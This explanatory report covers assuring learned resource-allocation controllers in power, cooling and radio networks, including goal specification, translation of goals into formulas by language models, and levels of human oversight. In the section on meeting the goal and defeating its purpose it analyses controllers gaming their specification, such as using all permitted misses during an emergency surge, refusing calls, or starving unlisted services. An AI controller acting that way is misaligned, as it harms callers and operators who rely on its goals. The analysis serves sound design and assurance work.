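# Assuring Learned Controllers That Allocate Resources in Critical Infrastructure

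## What learned controllers do in critical infrastructure

A learned controller is software that chooses control actions using a rule obtained from data or from trial and error, whereas older control software follows a rule that an engineer wrote. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) follows European usage in defining critical infrastructure as the physical or virtual systems that maintain a society's vital functions, such as health, safety and economic well-being. Much of the work of running these systems is dividing limited resources, such as the capacity of a radio mast, the cold water from a chiller or the room for current on a transmission line. The operator (the organisation that runs the infrastructure and answers for it, or its control-room staff) decides what the division should achieve, but with a learned controller, no person specifies how to achieve it.

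Engineers and regulators use three terms for justifying trust in such software. Verification shows, by proof, test or analysis, that a controller meets a stated requirement. Assurance combines this kind of evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. Certification is a formal decision, by the maker or an outside body, that the system meets stated requirements.

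### The control loop

Every controller repeatedly measures the system, computes an action and applies it to the equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop in the heating network of a research factory. Four devices supply the building and its machines: two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity, a gas boiler and a heat store. Every 180 seconds, the controller reads the storage temperatures, heat demand, energy prices and state of each device, then picks one of three settings for each device. The gas-fired devices can be off or on at one of two temperatures, and the store can discharge, idle or charge. This gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations, minus those ruled out by the heat-and-power units' minimum running time of three hours. Ordinary lower-level control logic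 operates the pumps and valves.

Measuring performance after a control command matters as much as measuring it before. Equipment in a mobile network acknowledges a command, but *SoK* (2026), a review of AI decision software in network control, treats the acknowledgement and a later change in measured performance as separate milestones. According to the review, only checking the outcome verifies the service.

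### Where the rule comes from

Industry mostly relies on fixed rules for the middle step, choosing the action. A hysteresis controller switches a boiler on below one temperature and off above a higher one. A PID controller moves a valve according to the error's size, running total and rate of change. An engineer can read such a rule and work out what it will do in any state. Lademann and colleagues consider fixed rules generally robust, but limited where the system is complex and its goals conflict, as low cost and a secure supply of heat often do.

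Optimisation over a written model requires more work from the engineer, who writes equations for the system and a list of limits. At each step, a solver then searches afresh for the best action within those limits. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) applies this method to a transmission grid. When a large data centre requests power, the grid operator solves for the output of each generator, the flow on each line and the amount of power to withhold, such that the grid's limits hold for every demand pattern in a specified set. If the solution withholds power, the operator can trace this to a congested line, a limit on how fast power may change, or the margin for uncertain demand, and can give the data centre that reason. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recommends classical optimisation for cooling because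 it is deterministic and transparent, and notes that it is absent from the research literature on data centres. Engineers can therefore consider classical optimisation as well as thermostats and neural networks.

A learned controller gets its rule by training. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, usually in a simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its parameters to maximize the total reward. At the research factory, the reward was a weighted sum of monetary costs (electricity, gas and maintenance) and penalties, such as those for missed temperatures and frequent switching. This training produces a function, typically a neural network, that turns readings into actions. An engineer has to run the function to find out what it does in a given state, because its behavior can't be read from the parameters.

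Engineers tell a learned controller what to do through its reward, and training can produce any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour they didn't intend. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the chilled-water valves of hotels. Hotels are hardly critical infrastructure, but cooling them poses much the same control problem as cooling a data centre. The reward gave no bonus for using less energy than the target, because the controller could have earned it by closing the valves while the rooms grew hot. Training data can also mislead a controller. The first version learned from a model fitted to building logs, in which open valves coincided with hot rooms because the old controller opened the valves when rooms were hot. For some units, the model reproduced that correlation and missed the cooling effect of an open valve.

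Learned controllers can still depend on a model written by engineers. The research factory's controller trained in a simulation that engineers had built and calibrated against the real plant. Even after calibration, the simulation missed the measured totals over two days by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. The learned controller ran stably on the real network, but Lademann and colleagues report a significant gap between its performance there and in simulation. The old, simpler rule-based logic stayed in place as a fallback controller, which took over from the learned one when the temperature in the middle of the buffer store left the range of 45 to 85 °C during production. This is only one installation, and a testbed, but it shows that a simulator score cannot replace a trial on the plant.

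### Time scales

A cooling loop that makes a decision every five minutes has 30,000 times as long between decisions as a radio loop that makes one every 10 milliseconds. This interval determines much of what a person can supervise.

Power grids have the widest range of control tasks. Sharma and Pursiainen list millisecond load balancing and the prevention of cascading failures among the tasks that people are physically too slow to do. But Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues report in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) that staff dealing with a congested line still combine forecasts, simulations and experience by hand.

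O-RAN, a set of specifications for radio networks with open interfaces, sets the time scales for control in mobile networks. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) describes a slow control loop of seconds or longer, which can draw on the history of many cells; a faster one of roughly 10 milliseconds to 1 second, which uses recent measurements; and a proposed one below 10 milliseconds, inside the base station. The software has only part of each interval for computation, because collecting data, sending the command and carrying it out take up the rest. Controllers can also run more slowly than the specification allows. The one in *A QoE-Driven Framework for O-RAN Network Slicing* (2026) sets the share of radio capacity that each service receives, and it runs once a second only because the base-station software reports no faster. Such a controller does not serve individual data packets.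 In the similar design of *An Explainable AI Framework for Dynamic Resource Management in Vehicular Network Slicing* (2025), the controller sets the allocation about once a second, and a scheduler that works in milliseconds carries it out.

Heat and water move slowly. The hotel controller computes a new command for each valve every five minutes, the same interval that DeepMind (2018) gave for Google's data-centre cooling. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) uses a three-day planning horizon for 14 sea gates on the Danish west coast, so that the controller can act before high water arrives.

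A controller that decides every five minutes makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift. At the research factory's interval it makes 160, and at one decision per second it makes 28,800. A conscientious person could look at each of 96 decisions but not at each of 28,800, so at that speed people can keep control only by setting goals and limits beforehand or by switching the controller off.

### Three meanings of "adapts"

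Descriptions of learned controllers often call them adaptive, and the word covers three quite different properties. A formula separates them. Write the decision rule as

a = π(s, g; θ)

where s stands for the current measurements, g for the goal, θ for the parameters that training produced, π for the rule and a for the resulting action. A controller may "adapt" because s changes, because g changes or because θ changes.

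When only s changes, a fixed rule responds to new measurements. A thermostat adapts in this sense, and so does a neural network with frozen parameters, though the network's responses can be subtle enough to look like learning. The hotel controller uses the last twenty steps of each unit's history as well as the current readings, so it can compute different commands for two valves in equally warm rooms using the same parameters.

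A trained controller can follow a change in the goal g without retraining if its inputs indicate the goal. The research factory needs water at 70 °C in production mode and at 55 °C in building mode, and the controller takes the mode as an input, so switching modes changes its target temperature. This works for goals that the training covered. The software will also accept a goal unlike any of them, but there is little reason to expect the controller to behave well.

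A change in θ, by contrast, replaces the rule that somebody tested with a different one. Ali and colleagues' device updates its parameters in two ways. Its room-temperature forecaster adjusts its parameters by one small step every five minutes. Its valve controller learns at two in the morning, with up to 10,000 updates on recorded data. An evaluator then scores the candidate on data from Sundays held out of training, and a promoted candidate replaces the old version between two decisions. The Danish gate design also relearns its strategy periodically, partly because sea levels are rising. It learns inside a digital twin (a simulated copy of the sea, the fjord and the gates) so that bad gate settings tried during learning don't affect the real coast. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a rule trained offline on a model of an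 industrial process, then fine-tunes it on live data to correct for differences between the model and the plant.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes learning during a deployment from learning between deployments, and notes that the two can overlap in practice. The difference is important to whoever has to approve the controller, because learning between deployments gives a person the chance to test new parameters before they control any equipment. A forecaster that learns every five minutes leaves no time for that test. Nightly learning leaves a short period in the middle of the night, and in the hotel design, software scores the new parameters instead of a person.

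### How far such controllers had come by late 2026

In power grids, learned software has mostly advised operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name GridOptions, which presents options to staff, as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports US federal funding for tools to support operators in real time, and PNNL, a US national laboratory, has announced tests of such tools with Amazon Web Services. Some automation goes beyond advice, and RAND, a research institute, notes that grid operators have started to use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults. Direct control has gone furthest in cooling. Google let a learned system control cooling in its data centres as early as 2018, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% from a learned controller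 in a production data centre. But controllers have mostly stopped learning before deployment. In their comparison of earlier heating and cooling systems, Ali and colleagues list two deployments outside the laboratory, both with frozen parameters. Their own controller, which learns nightly, has run only in shadow mode, computing commands for 104 units that the building does not execute. Radio is further behind. According to *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026), dividing radio capacity by service "remains largely unrealized" in commercial 5G networks, whether or not the software is learned.

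The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places strict duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act lists these uses in Annex III, for which the duties apply from 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set this date by amendment, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms it. For AI in products under the EU safety laws of Annex I, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

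### The example network

The example network is an invented radio network, simple enough to calculate with. No operator runs it, and its numbers come from no measurement. Every 10 seconds a learned controller divides 100 units of capacity among emergency calls, utility telemetry (the readings that pumps, substations and meters send to their owners) and public data. A day has 8,640 such intervals. The operator has set these goals:

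1. Emergency-call delay stays under 50 milliseconds in at least 99.9% of intervals.
2. Emergency calls never have fewer than 20 units.
3. Energy use is the lowest that Goals 1 and 2 allow.

Over a single day, Goal 1 allows at most eight of the 8,640 intervals to miss the target (0.1% is 8.64). Goal 2 is a hard limit, a condition that must hold at every moment, even if performance suffers. Goal 3 applies only among divisions that satisfy the other two goals, so the controller may not save energy by slowing the emergency line.

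In the notation above, s holds the current traffic, delays and radio conditions, g holds the three goals, and a is a division such as 30 units for emergency calls, 20 for telemetry and 50 for public data. A fixed rule might give emergency calls 40 units day and night, which is easy to check but probably wasteful. An optimiser would need an equation that links capacity to delay, and someone would have to update it as buildings go up and traffic changes. The learned controller learns its rule from recorded or simulated traffic. If emergency calls surge after a road accident and the controller gives them more units, only s has changed. If the operator raises the minimum in Goal 2 from 20 units to 25 before a festival, g has changed. If the controller retrains overnight on the festival's traffic, θ has changed, and the operator has not tested the version that divides capacity the next morning.

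The controller in the example makes a decision every ten seconds, which places it in O-RAN's slow loop, above a scheduler that works on a millisecond timescale. Even at that pace, it makes 2,880 decisions in an eight-hour shift, far too many for anyone to approve one at a time.

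## Turning an operator's goal into something that can be checked

Telecom engineers call an operator's goal an intent. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022, RFC 9315) defines an intent as a set of goals and outcomes that an operator declares without specifying how to achieve them. It is an informational document, not a standard, and represents the consensus of a research group at the Internet Research Task Force. Later papers on the subject often start from its definition. For example, an operator could declare an intent to use the network as fully as possible unless service falls 20% or more below its historical average. An instruction to set up a tunnel from A to B over path P would not qualify, because it specifies the means.

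Staff can understand an intent and still have no way to check whether it has been met. In another example from Clemm and colleagues, an operator wants the network to collect data whenever latency fluctuates significantly. Somebody has to choose a number for "significantly" before anyone can test the result. Clemm and colleagues expect this to take several rounds, in which the system proposes a more exact version of the intent and the operator confirms or corrects it.

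### What the words leave open

Goal 1 of the example network, which requires emergency-call delay under 50 milliseconds in at least 99.9% of intervals, is not yet specific enough to check. An interval lasts ten seconds and may contain many calls, so the engineer has to choose how to combine their delays into one number. If the engineer takes the average, nineteen calls at 40 milliseconds and one at 200 give 48, and the interval passes. The engineer also has to decide how to count intervals without a measurement. If these count as meeting the goal, a broken sensor can raise the percentage of intervals that pass.

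Goal 2, the minimum of 20 units, is a hard limit, so a single breach shows that the controller failed. Goal 1 tolerates breaches, so the operator has to count them over a fixed period. Goal 3, the lowest energy use, has no pass mark because nobody can observe the lowest use that a given day would have allowed. An engineer can only compare the controller with a reference, such as an optimiser that receives the whole day's traffic in hindsight. The operator can make the goal checkable by restating it as "no more than 5% above the hindsight optimum".

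### The constrained decision problem

Reinforcement learning maximises a number, and a constrained decision problem is the usual way to add limits to it. In each interval t the controller takes an action, collects a reward r and incurs a cost c. Training searches for the rule π that solves

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where E is the average over all the days that could occur under π, T is the number of intervals in a day (8,640 here) and d is the bound. A problem can have several costs, each with its own bound. Researchers often give later intervals less weight, to keep sums over an endless future finite, but a daily quota needs every interval to count the same.

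One way to enforce the bound is to adjust a penalty after each round of training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, measure the violation V, which is the expected cost minus the bound. They then change the penalty κ to max(0, κ + βV), where β is a step size, and subtract the penalty from the reward in the next round. Suppose the example network's controller starts with no penalty and misses an average of 20 intervals a day, against a bound of 8.64. With β = 0.1, κ rises from 0 to 1.136, and each missed interval now reduces the reward by that amount. If the retrained controller misses 5 a day, V is −3.64 and κ falls to 0.772.

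The method also accepts conditional limits, such as a minimum for region B that applies only if region A receives more than a certain amount. In simulations of medical supplies in Beijing and pesticide spraying in Saskatchewan, it satisfied such limits better than earlier algorithms. However, the limits apply to expected amounts, not to the amounts at each moment. Suppose the operator of the example network wants emergency calls to have 30 units whenever telemetry has more than 25. A controller that gives telemetry 20 units on average satisfies the averaged version because 20 is below 25, even if it gives telemetry 40 units and emergency calls 20 every evening.

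A bound on the average also allows very bad days. A controller could miss no intervals on 99 days out of 100 and 864 on the remaining day. Its average would be 8.64 a day, exactly the bound, yet emergency calls would be slow for 2.4 hours on the bad day. The bound does limit how often such days occur. By Markov's inequality, the chance of at least k misses in a day is at most 8.64/k, so the chance of at least 864 misses is at most 1%. An operator who cares about single days can instead count the days with more than eight misses and bound their expected number. The controller then needs the day's running count of misses as an input.

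A hard limit fits this form only if the bound is zero, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it practically never occurs. Penalty training may bring the average close to zero without reaching it. Goal 2 is easier to meet because it concerns the controller's own output. The engineer deletes every division with fewer than 20 emergency units from the list of actions.

### Signal temporal logic

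Signal temporal logic is a notation for conditions on measurements over time. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a grammar in which the smallest formulas are comparisons such as u ≥ 20, where u is the number of emergency units. "And", "not" and "until" build larger formulas from these. Two other operators are used often in practice. G[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every step from a to b steps from now, and F[a,b] φ means that φ holds during at least one of those steps. With the day's intervals numbered from 0 to 8,639, Goal 2 becomes G[0,8639](u ≥ 20).

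The notation has no operator for "99.9% of the time". An engineer can instead add a counter m, the number of missed intervals so far that day, and require that m never exceed 8.

| Goal | As a constrained decision problem | In signal temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delay under 50 ms in 99.9% of intervals | Cost of 1 per missed interval; expected daily cost at most 8.64 | G[0,8639](m ≤ 8) |
| 2. Never fewer than 20 emergency units | Divisions below 20 units deleted from the actions, or a cost of 1 per breach with a bound of 0 | G[0,8639](u ≥ 20) |
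| 3. Lowest energy | Reward equal to minus the energy used | No direct form; a daily ceiling B on energy used so far, e: G[0,8639](e ≤ B) |

A formula is either true or false of a given day, and its robustness score measures by how much. A positive score means that the day satisfied the formula, and a negative score means that it didn't. The score for a comparison is its margin, so "delay under 50" scores 50 minus the delay. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. G takes the lowest score in its window, and F takes the highest.

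Suppose the delay in four successive intervals is 42, 61, 58 and 46 milliseconds. The margins below a limit of 50 are 8, −11, −8 and 4 milliseconds. The score for "always under 50" is the lowest margin, −11, so the readings fail that requirement by 11 milliseconds. A weaker requirement is that delay always returns below 50 within two further intervals, G[0,1] F[0,2](delay < 50). The best margin is 8 among the first three intervals and 4 among the last three. The score is the lower of these, so the readings pass by 4 milliseconds.

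The score doesn't show how often a limit is broken, because under "always" it depends only on the worst moment. One interval at 61 milliseconds and five hundred intervals at 61 both score −11. The score can also combine goals measured in different units. If Goal 1 has 3 milliseconds to spare and Goal 2 has 10 capacity units to spare, "and" returns 3, but that comparison is meaningless until somebody decides how many milliseconds are equivalent to one capacity unit.

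### Eight missed intervals

The daily target allows eight misses, whenever they happen. Eight scattered misses would give a few callers a slight lag, but eight in a row are 80 seconds of continuous failure, possibly during a serious accident. In both cases, the counter m ends the day at 8 and the robustness score is 0. If the operator counts by calendar day, eight misses just before midnight and eight just after make 160 seconds of failure, yet both days still meet the target.

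The target is also a percentage of intervals, not of emergency calls. Suppose two calls arrive in each ordinary interval and twenty in each interval after an accident. Eight misses in ordinary intervals then affect 16 calls, while eight after the accident affect 160. Those 160 calls are 0.9% of that day's total, about nine times the 0.1% that "99.9%" suggests.

Signal temporal logic can express a limit on consecutive misses. The formula G[0,8637] F[0,2](delay < 50) rules out three missed 10-second intervals in a row, which limits any continuous failure to 20 seconds. An ordinary sum of penalties for missed intervals can't distinguish consecutive misses from scattered ones, because the total doesn't depend on their order. However, the engineer could have the controller track recent misses and add an extra penalty for the third in a row.

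### Meeting the goal and defeating its purpose

A controller that minimises energy saves the most by missing its delay target during a surge, which is the worst time to miss it. Suppose that each idle unit saves the same amount of energy, that keeping the delay under 50 milliseconds takes 22 emergency units in a quiet interval and 60 in a surge, and that Goal 2 sets a minimum of 20. A miss then saves 2 units in a quiet interval and 40 in a surge, so eight misses save 16 units in quiet intervals and 320 in the surge. The optimal solution to the problem as written is therefore to use all eight allowed misses during the emergency. Banning three misses in a row gives limited protection, because the controller can alternate two misses with one good interval and fit all eight into 110 seconds.

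Refused calls can also let a controller meet the goals without serving every caller. Many networks refuse new calls when capacity runs short, and a refused call has no delay to measure. Suppose that 20 units can comfortably carry ten calls and 25 people dial. The network refuses 15 calls, and the other ten have a delay of 40 milliseconds. Goals 1 and 2 are met and energy use is low, but 60% of the callers reach nobody. The operator can close this loophole by counting any interval with a refused emergency call as a miss.

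The example network's goals have a more obvious gap. None of them covers telemetry or public data, so the division that satisfies all three with the least capacity gives both services nothing. Pumps and substations would stop reporting to their owners, and every check would still pass. Whoever wrote the goals presumably took it for granted that the network should carry this traffic.

Engineers do guard against such shortcuts, as the designers of the hotel cooling controller did with closed valves, but someone has to think of each shortcut in advance.

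Software can find some gaps in a specification by trial. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of a simulated building where the software must pass through a middle area to reach a destination. The specified area includes a spot that the software cannot leave. If the software enters this spot, it satisfies the first half of the specification but can never complete the second. The paper's tool, AutoSpec, uses failed attempts to redraw the area without the trap. The paper calls the new specification a refinement of the old one if every run that satisfies the new one also satisfies the old.

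Counting refused calls as misses refines Goal 1 in this sense, and so does banning three misses in a row. An operator can therefore tighten a goal while keeping everything the earlier version guaranteed. But refinement may not correct a goal that was wrong from the start. If callers need 30 milliseconds and somebody wrote 50, a refinement may happen to produce 30, but the method doesn't require it. AutoSpec also looks for specifications that are easier to learn, but a specification can be easy to learn and still let the controller starve telemetry.

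### Goals that conflict

Suppose the operator repairs the omission by setting minimums of 15 units for telemetry and 30 for public data. With the 20 for emergency calls, the minimums total 65, which is within the 100 units available. Before a festival, a colleague raises the emergency minimum to 25 and the public-data minimum to 65, which brings the total to 105. *Towards zero-touch autonomy* (Njah, Jaafar and colleagues) calls this a conflict between policies. In this case, the operator can detect it by adding up the minimums before giving the controller the goals.

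They distinguish it from a conflict between a policy and the state of the network, which is harder to find. The original minimums leave at most 55 units for emergency calls, so they conflict with Goal 1 during a surge that needs 60, but not when traffic is light. To find the conflict in advance, the engineer has to test the goals against traffic that hasn't happened yet, which requires some estimate of how much capacity a surge needs.

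When two goals conflict, a priority order determines which one takes precedence. With emergency calls first, telemetry second and public data last, the surge in emergency calls gets 60 units, telemetry keeps its 15 and public data drops to 25. Clemm and colleagues include examples of intents that contain such an order, such as keeping certain traffic off one vendor's equipment even if that lowers service levels. The drawback is that under a strict order, the smallest gain on a higher goal outweighs any loss on a lower one.

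Weights avoid this by scoring every goal in the same points. Suppose an idle unit earns 1 point and a missed interval loses 50. In a surge that needs 60 units, a miss would gain 40 points from idle units and lose 50, so the controller serves the surge. In a surge that needs 75 units, a miss would gain 55, so the controller leaves the callers unserved. With these weights, it fails only in the largest emergencies. A much larger penalty would prevent this, but the engineer would have to know the largest surge in advance, and a very large penalty can make the energy reward too small by comparison to affect training. For emergency service, a strict order seems the better choice, with weights for the goals below it.

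Hossain and Aljoby (2026), in *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks*, propose checking for conflicts before activating a new intent. Their software translates the intent into a structured policy, compares it with the policies already in force and applies a rule to resolve any conflict. It passes any conflict it can't resolve to the operator. The idea is sensible, but its reliability is unknown because the paper is a doctoral research plan and gives no detection rates.

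Without such a check, training begins with the conflict unresolved. Under the penalty method of Zhang and colleagues, a bound that no rule can meet keeps V above zero, so the penalty grows in every round. An engineer who plots the penalties will notice this, but if it goes unnoticed, the trained controller will make a compromise that nobody chose.

### Translation by language models

Few control-room staff write temporal logic, so researchers have automated the translation from English into formulas. Language models are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), but their error rates are high.

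In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models translate English into linear temporal logic, which is related to signal temporal logic but uses true-or-false statements instead of measurements. They generated 1,475 random formulas, put each into English in four ways and asked the models to recover the formula. A program then checked whether each answer was logically equivalent to the original. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 68–69% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 63–67%, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew more complex. Random formulas can be more complex than anything an operator would ask for. The test was also hard to get right, and human reviewers rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 points.

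Engineering requirements include units and thresholds. The benchmark of Ye and colleagues has 28,880 such requirements in English and Chinese. In one, a condition given in feet and knots must be stated in metres and metres per second in the formula. On the English part, GPT-5.4 matched the reference formula in 22% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 26%. Strict matching understated the models' accuracy, however. When people judged a sample of 100 English outputs by meaning, they accepted 53% of those from Claude Opus 4.7. The small model that Ye and colleagues trained for the task also reached 53%. About one half is therefore a better estimate of the error rate than three quarters, but it is still far too high for anyone to use the output unread.

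Some translation errors are easy to overlook. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found good accuracy overall, but several models repeatedly reversed the "if-then" in one requirement. For the example network, "if there is a surge, emergency calls get 40 units" would become "if emergency calls get 40 units, there is a surge". A controller can satisfy the reversed formula by never giving emergency calls 40 units.

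Other translations have the right logical structure but refer to the wrong measurement. *GinSign* (2025) compared earlier translators on tasks with traffic lights, search and rescue, and warehouses. Two of them, both trained for translation, got the logical structure right in 95–100% of cases, but scored 39–74% when each term also had to match the right signal in the system. GinSign's own method reached 93–98%, so this part of the problem looks tractable where the list of signals is known. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports the same weakness in two older general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They often wrote valid formulas with signal names that didn't exist in the system, and no more than about 15% of their translations were correct. In the example network, "emergency delay" could be matched to the delay of accepted calls, which would again leave refused calls out of the check.

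Since the translations are unreliable, it would help to know which ones to distrust. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a filter around GPT-5.2, which got 42–55% of the translations into signal temporal logic wrong, depending on difficulty. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task got about 2% wrong, so some of GPT-5.2's errors may come from unfamiliar conventions. The filter samples five translations and checks whether they agree. It also has one language model translate the formula back into English and another compare the result with the original instruction. Agreement was weak evidence of correctness, as 37.5% of the translations on which the samples agreed were wrong. In 114 cases, the benchmark paired the same instruction with conflicting formulas, so no translator could have got them all right.

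The operator sets the filter a risk budget, which is the maximum share of all instructions for which it may accept a wrong formula. At a budget of 10%, the filter accepted formulas for 35% of the instructions and withheld an answer on the rest. If it uses the whole budget, 10 of every 35 accepted formulas are wrong, or roughly 29%. The method can't certify a budget below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of translations with known answers, so an operator who will tolerate only one accepted error per thousand instructions needs at least 999 such translations. The guarantee also assumes that new instructions resemble the old ones. When Wang and colleagues turned off the part of the filter that screens out unfamiliar instructions and tested it on instructions of a different difficulty, the risk rose to 11–15%.

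There is less evidence from telecoms. *Agentic AI for Intent-Based Network Management*, by Mekrache and Ksentini, demonstrated GPT-4 agents that turn a sentence into commands for a network's management software and carry them out. The slides show successful runs but give no error rates. Njah and colleagues list invented output and the scarcity of good training data among the open problems.

In Bayat and colleagues' system, a program with fixed rules turns the formula back into English, and the user must confirm this version before the software builds any part of the controller. Fixed rules are a good choice here because a second language model could hide the first one's mistake. With fixed rules, a reversed "if-then" would appear in the English version, where a user who reads closely could catch it.

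### Does meeting the specification mean doing what the operator wants?

People who approve controllers often reason that the controller meets its specification and therefore does what the operator wants. The inference needs four premises:

1. The goals, as the operator worded them, contain everything that the operator cares about.
2. The formulas mean the same as the words, and refer to the right measurements.
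3. The controller satisfies the formulas whenever it is in use.
4. The operator still wants what the goals describe.

Premise 1 is false for the example network as first defined, since its goals permit a network without telemetry. No calculation on the formulas would have revealed this, because the formulas are consistent and a controller can satisfy them. One can test the premise by constructing days that satisfy every formula and asking control-room staff whether they would accept them. They would reject a day without telemetry at once. The test covers only the days someone thought to construct, so passing it doesn't prove the premise.

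Premise 2 is doubtful whenever a language model wrote the formulas and nobody compared them with the original wording. A program can decide whether two linear temporal logic formulas are equivalent, but a person has to judge whether a formula matches a sentence.

Premise 3 is the only one that engineers can hope to prove, and how to prove it for a neural network is a separate subject. The usefulness of a proof depends on the form of the goal. For example, a proof that the expected number of misses is at most 8.64 a day puts only a weak limit on how many will occur tomorrow. Evidence gathered before deployment can also become outdated, because a system may meet an intent at first and gradually stop doing so. Clemm and colleagues call this intent drift.

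Premise 4 can fail even if the software has no faults. For example, the operator's goals for an ordinary week may be wrong during a festival, and a controller that keeps meeting them will then consistently misallocate resources.

The premises also conflict, because a goal closer to the operator's purpose is usually harder to prove. Goal 2 is easy to guarantee because it concerns the controller's own output, but callers don't care about units. If bad weather or a new building weakens the signal, 20 units carry fewer calls even though the limit still holds. Delay is much closer to what callers care about, but it depends on traffic and radio conditions that the controller doesn't determine. The share of emergency callers who reach help in time would be closer still, but a controller that divides radio capacity could guarantee almost nothing about it. This trade-off is a good reason to keep both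 kinds of goal and to record which ones have been proved.

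## Levels of autonomy

After writing down its goals, an operator must still decide how much of the work of meeting them the machine should do. A control task is usually divided into sensing, analysis, decision, execution and goal-setting, and an autonomy level is defined by which of these steps the machine performs without a person. The level has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. A thermostat senses the temperature, decides whether to heat and switches the boiler by itself, but when a large neural network drafts advice for a grid control room, staff still make the decision and do the switching.

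### Grading each step

In their 1978 report *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished ten levels of autonomy. At level 1 the person makes every decision. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or a single suggestion, and the person chooses. At level 5 the computer carries out its own choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces the choice early enough for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and decides for itself whether to report at levels 9 and 10. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

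At level 5 the controller acts only if a person approves its decision, while at level 6 it acts unless a person objects. Suppose the only person on duty in the example network's control room leaves the desk for ten minutes, which is 60 intervals. At level 5 the division of capacity stays as it was, even if there is a serious accident, whereas at level 6 the controller carries out 60 decisions that nobody has seen.

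In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens graded automation separately for four steps, because a single number doesn't show which steps the machine has taken over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A tool that collects every alarm on a power grid and ranks the likely causes would score high on the first two steps and low on the last two. They advised designers to choose each grade first by its effect on the people involved, then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors. They accepted fully automatic decisions where a person has too little time to respond. Their model has no grade for setting goals, which the operator of a learned controller still does.

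### The scales in use

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, and 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, both grade the autonomy of networks from 0 to 5. 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, in TS 28.100, assigns each of five kinds of task to people, the system or both. The first four, awareness, analysis, decision and execution, closely match the four steps of Parasuraman and colleagues. The fifth is intent handling, which 3GPP's *Concepts and background* defines as translating an intent into detailed operations and reporting whether the network has fulfilled it.

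The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses three levels in its guidance on machine learning. For critical infrastructure in general, Sharma and Pursiainen propose four modes of human oversight instead of numbered levels. The table lists TM Forum's name first where the two telecom scales have different names for a level.

| Scale | Grade | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
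| Telecom networks | 0. Manual | At most, helps with monitoring | Everything else |
| | 1. Assisted | Part of execution and awareness | All analysis, decisions and intent handling |
| | 2. Partial, or preliminary | All execution; part of awareness and analysis | All decisions and intent handling |
| | 3. Conditional, or intermediate | All execution and awareness; part of analysis and decision | All intent handling |
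| | 4. High, or advanced | All execution, awareness, analysis and decision; part of intent handling | The rest of intent handling |
| | 5. Full | All five tasks | Nothing routine |
| Aviation | 1. Assistance | Supplies information or supports a choice | Decide and act |
| | 2. Teaming | Decides and acts on its share of a task | Direct or supervise it, and take over if necessary |
| | 3. Advanced automation | Decides and acts without continuous supervision | Step in when needed (3A), or not at all (3B) |
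| Critical infrastructure | Human in command | Works within limits that people set | Set goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation |
| | Human in the loop | Waits for approval of high-impact actions | Approve each such action beforehand |
| | Human on the loop | Acts by itself | Watch, interrupt or take back control |
| | Human out of the loop | Acts by itself, within preset limits and with a fallback | Nothing routine |

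The 3GPP and TM Forum scales use the same level numbers but measure different things. 3GPP grades only who performs a task. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) also describes the technology: fixed rules at level 2, programmable policies at level 3, and "AI modeling and continuous learning" at level 4. A hand-written optimiser could therefore perform every task that 3GPP requires at level 4 and still not match TM Forum's description. That description also creates a problem for assurance, because a controller that keeps learning fits level 4 better but is harder to test.

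Of the four oversight modes, being in command concerns a controller's goals and limits, while the other three concern its individual actions. An operator can therefore be in command of a controller that nobody watches, so the modes are not successive levels of oversight. Sharma and Pursiainen expect infrastructure to use several modes at once and to switch between them.

### The example network on each scale

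Suppose engineers wrote the example network's goals as formulas by hand. The controller applies each new division without an operator's approval, and a screen in the control room shows the division next to an off switch. This is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

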